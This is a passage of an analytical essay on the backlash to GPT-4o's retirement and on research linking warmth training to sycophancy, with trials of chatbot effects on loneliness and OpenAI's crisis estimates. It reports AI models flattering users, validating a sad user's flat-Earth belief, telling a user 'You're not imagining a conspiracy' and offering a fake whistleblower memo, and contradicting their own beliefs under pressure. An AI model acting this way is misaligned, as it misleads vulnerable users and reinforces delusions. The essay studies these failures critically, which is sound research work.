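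The coding of the posts adds some uncertainty. Naito and a version of GPT-5 classified the posts separately, and Naito settled the disagreements. The paper reports a kappa of 0.82, but their labels differed on 27 of the 150 posts, which would put kappa nearer 0.7. Sarcasm caused many of the disagreements over English posts, and ambiguous emotion caused many of those over Japanese posts. Still, the difference between the languages is probably too large for coding errors to explain entirely.

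Chinese-language users expressed grief too. Lin quotes a Xiaohongshu user who cried for a whole day, and describes others who reported a loss of appetite. Some users there and on other platforms found GPT-5 "mechanical", "rigid" and "somewhat condescending". A warm chatbot can also be condescending, so adding friendly phrases to GPT-5 would not have helped someone who felt that it talked down to them.

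*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) avoids one weakness of the hashtag samples by including posts regardless of the opinion they expressed. It draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about chatbots. The researchers used a language model to classify posts as positive, neutral or negative about the model they mentioned, and compared periods of equal length before and after each release. On a test set of 150 posts, the language model's labels matched the majority of three human readers fairly well.

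After GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. This was the worst shift after any OpenAI release in the data. The neutral share fell by 6.8 points, so negative posts mostly replaced neutral ones. Users complained about removed features and a forced upgrade, and some described losing a companion. Complaints about poorer performance and inconsistent behaviour also rose sharply. Sentiment partly recovered with the next version, GPT-5.1, mainly because people complained less, and there was little sign of new enthusiasm.

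A bad reaction to a release does not prove attachment. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had an even worse one, with positive posts down 8.1 points and negative posts up 16. Many of those users were annoyed because the service kept failing under heavy demand. GPT-4o also had a difficult launch in May 2024. Posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose 19.4 points, the largest rise for any theme in the data, because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and camera features that most people could not yet use. How people receive a model in its first weeks is evidently a poor guide to how they will feel when it is retired.

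Attachment to GPT-4o also looks milder, on average, than attachment to a chatbot used specifically for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the change to GPT-5 with posts about Replika, a companion app whose maker removed erotic role-play. Replika's users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health and more often said that they had lost their companion's personality completely. In both groups, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. One would expect the milder average for ChatGPT if some of its users were as attached as Replika's and many others used it for ordinary tasks.

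### People who did not want it back

People who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o, so they hardly appear in Lai's or Wu's samples. Lin, who read some of their posts, reports that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable than GPT-4o, but gives no counts. GPT-5's supporters on Reddit particularly valued its coding ability.

It isn't clear how many of the users who preferred GPT-5 liked its manner. A programmer who prefers it because its code works may not care about its tone, or may even wish it were friendlier. Others do want a plain tone, and see expressions of sympathy as more text to read before the answer. Altman was referring to these users when he wrote in August that some want "cold logic".

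Users who had complained about flattery in April 2025 also opposed GPT-4o's manner. They can't all be counted as supporters of a colder model, because a person can dislike fawning without wanting a cold chatbot. They also didn't necessarily oppose the GPT-4o that came back in August, since OpenAI had withdrawn the worst update months earlier.

OpenAI pointed to signs that people liked GPT-5. According to Futurism, Altman told The Verge a week after the launch that API traffic had doubled in 48 hours, that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day and that many users loved the automatic switching between models. This is weak evidence that people liked the model's manner. API traffic comes from developers, who often don't care how a chatbot treats a lonely person, and Futurism suggests that some of the new ChatGPT users were curious after reading about the disastrous launch.

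Some opponents of GPT-4o thought it was bad for people, whether or not they enjoyed it. In November 2025 roon, the OpenAI employee who had been receiving pleas to restore the model, posted that it was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon. Wu reproduces the post, which roon later deleted. By "aligned" he presumably meant that a model reliably behaves as it should. He objected to GPT-4o's effect on people, so users' love for it would not answer his objection. People who think a model is harmful may even find its popularity more worrying.

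Others mocked GPT-4o's defenders. Lin describes Reddit users who dismissed them as people who used ChatGPT only to chat and did no real work, or who were so lonely and unloved that they had turned to AI for company. Lin also criticises Altman, who in an interview on 8 August presented the resistance as a wish for a "yes man". Lin thinks Altman and GPT-5's supporters were too quick to blame every complaint on emotional attachment, when many critics had posted screenshots in which GPT-4o gave the better answer. People choose which screenshots to post, so these can't show which model was better overall, but they do show that some critics had specific complaints about the quality of GPT-5's answers.

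The mockery was common enough to become a grievance. Wu found 3,563 posts, or 13 per cent of those that made a demand, that objected to descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional, or to claims that the campaign consisted of fake accounts. The mockery may also have distorted the evidence. People who expect ridicule for missing a companion might say instead that they need GPT-4o for work, or might not post at all, while people who feel insulted may post more often and more dramatically. It is hard to know which effect was larger.

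### How many people wanted the warmth

Altman estimated that only "a very small percentage" of users were in parasocial relationships, but he gave no number and did not explain how OpenAI had arrived at the estimate. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, he was referring to forums such as r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss romantic relationships with chatbots. When asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, he said "not an ounce".

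In the interview that Futurism quotes, Altman distinguished this small group from "hundreds of millions of other people" who had no such relationship with ChatGPT but had grown used to a chatbot that was supportive and "would validate certain things". The distinction is useful because people can notice that a chatbot has become curt without thinking of it as a friend.

The second group is less well defined than the first. Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million at the time, so "hundreds of millions" may include most of them. Altman was describing people who had become used to the model's manner, and many of them may have adjusted to the new one within days without ever wanting the old one back. His description also doesn't separate warmth from validation, though some of these people may have missed a friendly tone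 and others may have missed being told they were right.

The hashtag samples can't show how many people missed GPT-4o. Wu's 6,270 accounts are fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly users, but most people who dislike a change never post about it. If one in ten of those who missed GPT-4o posted under the hashtag, about 63,000 people missed it, but if only one in a thousand did, the total is about 6.3 million.

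The percentages for each reason have the same limitation. People in distress may be more likely to post than people with a mild preference for GPT-4o's style, which would make attachment more common on X than among everyone who missed the model. Wu warns that the sample cannot represent the views of all GPT-4o users, and Lai adds that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their feelings. Rahimzadeh and colleagues think the people who discuss chatbots on Reddit are probably more technically minded than most users.

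OpenAI had better data, but when it reported that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, it did not say whether it meant all users or only those whose plan included the model. If 2 per cent of users paid, as the figure in Zvi's collection implies for August 2025, and ChatGPT still had 700 million users, then 0.1 per cent of all users would be about 700,000 people a day, or one paying user in twenty, while 0.1 per cent of paying users would be about 14,000. The number of users had probably changed by then, but with 2 per cent paying, the first estimate would still be fifty times the second.

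Another reason for caution is that few people change the model that a service gives them. After GPT-5's launch, Altman reported that the share of users using a slower reasoning model each day had risen from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers and from under 1 to 7 per cent among free users. Willison (2025) took the low earlier figures as a sign of how few people had used the menu to move away from GPT-4o. By the same reasoning, neither GPT-4o's long popularity as the default nor its low use as a legacy model shows which model people preferred. By January 2026 anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to pay, find it on a menu and accept that ChatGPT might pass emotional messages to a different model.

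Experiments measure liking better, because researchers choose which replies people see and every participant gives an opinion. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal conflicts, people rated sycophantic replies more highly on average, but in Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars, open compliments made people trust a chatbot that agreed with them less.

Neither result shows how many people would choose a warm reply over a plain one. A higher average rating could mean that almost everyone liked the sycophantic chatbot slightly more, or that some people liked it much more and others disliked it. The experiments also covered a narrow range of topics, and neither tested the same person on different kinds of tasks. People in the middle of a quarrel may want support that they would find tiresome when asking about self-driving cars.

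Some of the disagreement over GPT-4o may exist within individuals. One user, for example, liked to switch between o3 and GPT-4.5 for different tasks. Lai quotes another who turned to GPT-4o when feeling down or depressed. If a survey asked these people to choose one manner for everything, they would have to give up something they wanted. To find out how far tastes differ, researchers would need to show the same people warm, neutral and flattering replies to several kinds of request, on good days and bad ones. They would also need to recruit participants without regard to whether they had complained about GPT-5.

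## How training for warmth can produce agreement

Some of the people who missed GPT-4o wanted a friendlier chatbot than GPT-5 but didn't want to be told they were right. To satisfy them without bringing back the flattery, OpenAI would have to train a model to be warm without also training it to agree. A single reply can easily be both warm and candid, as with the meal-kit business. But training changes a model's general behavior, so training meant to change its tone may also change the substance of its replies.

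### How agreement gets into the training

Developers often show people pairs of replies and train a separate reward model to predict which reply people will pick. The reward model then scores the chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning. People tend to pick replies that make them feel supported, which can lead to sycophancy in two ways.

Training for warmth can produce agreement partly because people enjoy agreement for its own sake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply. A reward model that learns from such choices will give agreement a higher score. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI used as a reward signal in the April 2025 update, can have the same effect.

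Training can also reward agreement even when raters care only about tone. Suppose 70 per cent of warm replies agree with the user but only 40 per cent of plain ones do, because kind people often avoid contradicting each other. Raters see 100 random pairs, each with one warm and one plain reply, and always pick the warm one. In about 42 pairs, the winner agrees with the user and the loser doesn't. A warm disagreement beats a plain agreement in only about 12. Unless the reward model separates tone from substance very well, it will learn to favour agreement. Those 12 pairs could help it separate the two, so adding more like them should help.

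Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in text written by people, warm language often appears alongside a reluctance to contradict, because people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships. A model that learns to write more warmly may therefore also become more reluctant to contradict users. They offer this as a possible explanation and have not tested it.

Human raters may get too much of the blame for sycophancy, however. Yang and colleagues measured it at each training stage in three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They tested whether each model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, echoed the user's opinions, and validated people who asked for personal advice. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example replies, the models were already at least 92 per cent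 as sycophantic as they were after training on people's preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Much of the social sycophancy appeared before preference training. On the personal advice test, the models scored 41 to 53 per cent before post-training and about 75 to 84 per cent after learning from examples. Yang and colleagues also found that the training data that most strongly activated an internal marker of sycophancy contained many words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the data that activated it least was drier and more factual. This fits the idea that cheerful language and agreement go together, although the marker may partly be responding to the cheerful words themselves.

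These results don't rule out raters' preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Many of the example replies were written by other language models that had already gone through preference training, so people's tastes may have shaped the examples. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred replies also scored higher on the sycophancy marker than the rejected ones. But the results suggest that a developer could make a model more sycophantic just by training it to imitate the wrong examples.

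### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of warm examples without using raters' preferences. They took 1,617 shared ChatGPT conversations, balanced across factual, creative, technical and advice requests, refusals and other exchanges. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that it had.

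They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. The models were Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People who compared the results rated the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

The researchers tested each model before and after this training. They used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), along with 125 prompts that tested whether a model would promote conspiracy theories. They reworded the medical questions to sound like a user asking about a relative. In some versions the user also expressed a feeling, a wrong belief or both. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements.

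| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| All four, nothing added | 7.4 |
| All four, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All four, user defers to or admires the model | 5.2 |
| All four, user states a wrong belief | 11 |
| All four, user states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

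The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, so an average rise of 7.4 percentage points is large, a relative increase of about 60 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so 7.4 is the safer figure to quote.

In one of the paper's examples, a user who is "feeling down about everything lately" says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. In another example, from Ibrahim and colleagues' summary of the study, someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one describes coughing as "an interesting response".

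Sadness increased the damage more than any other feeling or attitude, while anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no significant difference. Sad users are probably also more likely than most to want a warm reply.

A good part of the increase in errors seems to have been ordinary inaccuracy rather than sycophancy. Warm models had error rates 11 points higher than the originals when the user stated a wrong belief, and about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 points can be due to the stated belief. Some of the other errors may still have come from a tendency to agree with people, since a question about a popular misconception can lead a model towards it even if the user gives no opinion.

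### What the cold control rules out

Fine-tuning on any examples can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth caused the damage. They rewrote the same conversations in a cold style and fine-tuned some of the models on those instead. The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), used Qwen-32B and Llama-70B for this comparison. The 2026 journal version added GPT-4o.

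The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They also made consistently fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions. The cold and warm models were trained on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten for each. If the choice of conversations or the extra training had caused the errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

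Other checks made it less likely that the extra errors came from general damage to the models. The warm models did about as well as before in mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

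The control does not show that friendliness alone caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Their idea of warmth included validating language, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings in every reply may easily start validating their claims. A friendly style with fewer validating phrases might have caused fewer errors. The comparison is also less exact for GPT-4o because its cold version was unstable in training, so the researchers had to adjust it in smaller steps than the warm one.

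Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three models to be warm, with no extra training. The loss of accuracy was usually smaller and less consistent than with warmth training, though it reached 14 points for Qwen-32B when users stated wrong beliefs.

### Attempts to keep the two apart

The study had no version trained on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) included one in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used 15,870 shared ChatGPT conversations to fine-tune three versions each of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with about eight billion weights. They trained one version on the original replies, one on warm rewrites, and one on replies whose tone depended on the subject.

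Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on warm ones. Llama's score on TruthfulQA fell by 9 points either way. DeepSeek lost 14 points on general knowledge with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones, while Llama and Qwen each lost 4 points more with the warm replies. Shi and colleagues blame most of the damage on a mismatch between the long, chatty conversations in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

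This seems to conflict with the cold control, which the main text of their paper does not discuss. Model size may explain the difference. Any retraining seems to damage small models more, and Llama-8B was the only model in the Oxford study to lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations. Their result is good evidence that fine-tuning for things other than warmth can also damage a small model, but it provides little evidence about Llama-70B or GPT-4o, which cold training barely harmed.

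Shi and colleagues then tried 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the tests. This time warm training lowered scores by at most 2 points on TruthfulQA and 3 on general knowledge. This is some of the best evidence that a model can become warmer without becoming much less accurate.

Honesty fared worse. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it. Warm training lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone depended on the subject, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. A model may therefore keep its knowledge but contradict it more often under pressure. But the test has only 125 questions, and warm training had raised Qwen's score by 34 points in the earlier experiment, so these numbers aren't very stable.

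The study can't establish whether warm training increased agreement. On its sycophancy test, the original models already sided with the user about 94 to 96 per cent of the time, which left little room for an increase. Teaching Llama to answer firmly in such cases reduced its rate only to about 90 per cent.

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which is closer to the mechanism described above. The model became more empathetic, but also less honest, worse at recalling facts and slightly more sycophantic. This was a single run on one small model, so it only weakly supports the theory.

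Another way to reduce agreement is to change the model's internal activity directly. Yang and colleagues recorded this activity when a model agreed with the user and when it did not. They then added the average difference to the model's activity as it wrote new replies, or subtracted it. Adding it raised sycophancy from 23 to about 50 on a 100-point scale in SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but made almost no difference in OLMo 3. Subtracting it lowered sycophancy to 16 or 17 in all three models, with little loss of coherence. But the test used just 20 prompts, and the drop was clearly larger than chance only in OLMo 3. The researchers did not measure warmth, so the less sycophantic replies may also have been colder.

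Better training examples may also help. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) study a related problem. Warmth training can make it easier to trick a model into producing harmful material. Their training examples pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. These examples require the model to stay friendly with a difficult user, which ordinary friendly conversations seldom teach it to do.

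### GPT-4o and its successors

Researchers trained these models for experiments, and OpenAI's training is more elaborate. If OpenAI had separated warmth from sycophancy, GPT-5 should have been as empathetic as GPT-4o but less sycophantic. Separate studies measured the empathy and sycophancy of OpenAI's models, but they tested different versions.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, published in March 2026, used the API and did not test the ChatGPT product. It compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist designed 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, each with ten scripted messages from the user. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each model, which gave them 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply on six qualities from 1 to 10. The average scores for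 three of them were:

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at detecting when someone was in danger. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But the newer models were more likely to give advice that the scoring rules reserve for professionals. When a user described panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

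The empathy result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which may have hidden a difference in how the models behave without that instruction. The scoring software belongs to the first author's company, and nobody had yet validated its scores against clinicians' ratings. The study also doesn't measure sycophancy, so it can't show whether the newer models agreed with users less.

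The paper suggests that people loved GPT-4o because its empathy varied more, which gave them memorable high points. The evidence for this is thin. The standard deviation of the empathy scores was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, but it was higher still for o4-mini, at 0.81, and users did not mourn that model in the same way. The paper attributes this to o4-mini being mainly a model for developers, but ChatGPT users could select it too.

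In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and the Instant version of GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. They used the same 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience in each setup, for a total of 56 conversations. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two people and a version of GPT-5 graded every reply for four kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four kinds of good behaviour, including pushing back.

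In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o told the user "You're not imagining a conspiracy" and praised them for "mapping a structural blind spot". It then offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with the vials. GPT-5 was less sycophantic and pushed back more, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

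GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did somewhat better through the API than in ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation presents these API versions as matching the models in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may add instructions and filters. It may also pass sensitive messages to another model, in which case GPT-4o did not write every reply attributed to it.

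API results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API, but by early October the ratio had reversed. The results of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* may therefore not apply to the ChatGPT that people were using, or even to the same API models a few months later.

Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations for each model and interface, and their human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT is still large enough to take seriously. But the graders did not rate warmth, so GPT-5 may have become less sycophantic partly by becoming colder. GPT-5-mini's empathy scores can't be used to check this, because GPT-5-mini was a different model and was instructed to be warm.

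### How strong the link is

To find out whether a model can be warm without being sycophantic, researchers have to score both traits in the same conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) does this with 500 simulated situations in which a user pressures a model over five messages. In one example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects the delay was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A model can fail by endorsing the accusation, ignoring the frustration, or doing both.

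The eight widely used models in the study tended to give in to the user under sustained pressure, and to become cold or dismissive when the researchers told them to prioritise accuracy. The failure rates probably overstate what happens in everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each situation and preferred the one that another model had failed. Even so, reducing sycophancy without losing warmth was evidently still difficult in September 2026, more than a year after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update.

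Common training methods seem to have a strong tendency to link warmth with agreement, but there is no good evidence that the link is unavoidable. The cold control makes it hard to attribute the effect to fine-tuning alone, at least in larger models. However, Shi and colleagues largely preserved factual accuracy by changing the examples, which suggests that warmth doesn't always make models less accurate. It is less clear that anyone has preserved honesty or resistance to sycophancy in the same way.

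Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on replies that disagree kindly, such as those of skilled therapists. This makes sense if the problem is that the training data contains too little warm disagreement. But Pulipaka and colleagues caution that no training method is an established fix yet, and that even carefully filtered data can produce sycophancy. Until there is an established fix, a developer that makes its chatbot warmer should expect it to agree with users more, and should test for that separately before release.

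## Why the same replies help one user and harm another

A chatbot that tends to agree with people affects users differently depending on whether they are right, what they do next and who else they talk to. Little of this may appear in the conversation.

### One sentence, two listeners

Suppose a chatbot tells two people, "You are right to trust your feelings."

A woman writes that her partner reads her messages, controls her money and has twice blocked the door when she tried to go out. He tells her she is too sensitive. She wants to leave him, and asks whether she is overreacting. Her fear is a reasonable response to what he has done, but he has taught her to doubt it. The sentence may help her act on good evidence she already has. Leaving an abusive partner can be dangerous, so a good reply would also help her find a helpline and plan a safe way out.

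A man has written that his neighbours are spying on him. He hears footsteps overhead whenever he changes rooms, and yesterday one of them looked up at his window. He also asks whether he is overreacting. His fear is as real as hers, but he has little evidence apart from the fear. If a chatbot tells him to trust that fear, he may stop sleeping, tape over his windows or confront the people upstairs.

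The sentence is fair support for the woman and sycophancy towards the man, yet both of them may well press thumbs-up.

A more cautious reply can fail in the opposite way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample answer to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In it, ChatGPT takes the user's fear seriously, tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. It also explains that anxious people can feel targeted, but that this "doesn't mean it's actually happening". This would be kind and sensible to tell the man, but the woman has heard much the same from her partner for years, and hearing it from a chatbot might persuade her to stay.

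A chatbot can do better by acknowledging the fear and asking what happened. The woman can describe things her partner did, while the man can mostly describe his suspicions. This isn't a reliable test, because some frightened people struggle to describe what has happened to them, some delusions are very detailed, and some neighbours do spy.

### The user's state, requests and time

The same words can affect users differently depending on their state of mind. Praise for boldness might help a depressed person who has put off a job application for months, but it would encourage the symptoms of someone in a manic episode who feels brilliant, hardly sleeps and is about to spend their savings. A bereaved person who wants comfort may not be making a decision that agreement could distort, but agreement could do real damage if they ask whether the death was their fault. Lonely people may spend more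 time with a chatbot and have fewer people to contradict it.

Researchers could not ethically assign people with mania or delusions to a sycophantic chatbot, so the evidence about this group comes mainly from individual cases and simulated conversations. Randomised trials mostly recruit from the general population.

One of these trials used GPT-4o itself, before the sycophantic update of April 2025. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use,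 adjusting for each person's starting level.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, and growing loneliness may have led them to talk more, so this does not show that the extra use harmed them. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

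Some traits were associated with worse results. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the study than their starting loneliness would predict, and so were people who avoid their own emotions. People depended more on the chatbot if they had used companion apps before, trusted it more or saw it as a friend. But people who thought the chatbot was concerned about their feelings spent more time with others. Fang and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. They measured trust and friendship only at the end, so dependence may have increased people's trust instead of the other way round.

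The evidence about topics is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations reduced contact with others among people who already had little, and reduced dependence among those who started out more dependent. An isolated and dependent person might therefore become less dependent on the chatbot but have even less contact with other people.

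A warmer manner was not clearly harmful in this trial. OpenAI had instructed the engaging voice to be more responsive and expressive in both words and intonation, but its users did not end up worse off than those who used text or the neutral voice. Among people who started out more dependent on the chatbot, the engaging voice led to less dependence than text did. However, every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether any of them would have been better off without one.

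OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, also describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The vast majority of conversations showed no signs of empathy, affection or support. Even among the thousand users who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's voice mode on a given day, only a small group had emotional conversations much of the time. Members of that group were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but the analysis does not show whether using it this way is good for them.

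### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of a chatbot's manner more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. The eager versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of their own. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their emotional lives or British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

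At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank too. Yet people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. After a month, their emotional health, loneliness and social connections were no better or worse than those of people who had used the cold versions.

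People also preferred moderate friendliness to extreme friendliness. The second-friendliest version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the friendliest put some people off.

These averages conceal quite different reactions. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month:

| Liking for the chatbot | Sadness at parting | Share of participants |
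|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Did not rise | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues see the pattern in the last row as a sign of dependency, because these people found it harder to part from something they enjoyed less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also emotional, it was about one more for every 11. These people did not necessarily have a clinical problem. The evidence for the one-in-23 figure is modest (a one-sided p-value of 0.025).

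People who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotions group was no worse off and the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have taken time away from something more useful, rather than harming people directly. This is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation.

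Emotional conversations also increased reliance on the chatbot by about 9 points, whereas personal topics reduced dependence in the MIT trial. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it as reliance, and both can be healthy. Fang and colleagues measured dependence by asking about distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

The trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement. When the researchers increased the model's relationship-seeking, its sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 per cent, though this was across a somewhat wider range than they used with participants. Some apparent effects of companionship may therefore come from being told one is right.

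### Memory and other people

Many chatbots can now remember information from earlier conversations. If the man mentions a passing suspicion about his neighbours on Monday and asks for help with his insomnia on Thursday, the chatbot might connect the two and make the suspicion a recurring topic. Memory could also help him, because, as OpenAI notes, warning signs can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. The company has tested "safety summaries" to make such patterns easier to recognise.

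Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that remembered previous sessions. People noticed the difference, rating its memory 84 out of 100 compared with 33 for the version without memory, but the memory had little effect on their attachment and none on their health. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary users, but it is a poor test of what memory does to a delusion, which may need weeks of confirmation to take hold.

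Long conversations present a similar risk, because the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the areas the company needed to improve.

Other people can correct a chatbot's mistakes. A friend who knows the building might tell the man that the family upstairs has a toddler. The woman's sister might tell her that she has seen the partner's behaviour too. But a sycophantic chatbot may make people less likely to have these conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort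 to be understood, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. The differences were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), and the researchers asked only about expectations, so these people may still have talked to their friends.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot was linked to lower well-being through less contact with people. Apart from this indirect link, companionship at the first survey had almost no association with well-being at the second among people who kept using a chatbot (0.01 on a standardised scale). These results fit the idea that chatbots do harm when they replace people, but also the idea that people turn to chatbots when their friendships are already fading.

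### How many people show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a serious problem in a given week. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
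| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people fall into more than one category, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million. On attachment, OpenAI is mainly concerned about emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, obligations or well-being.

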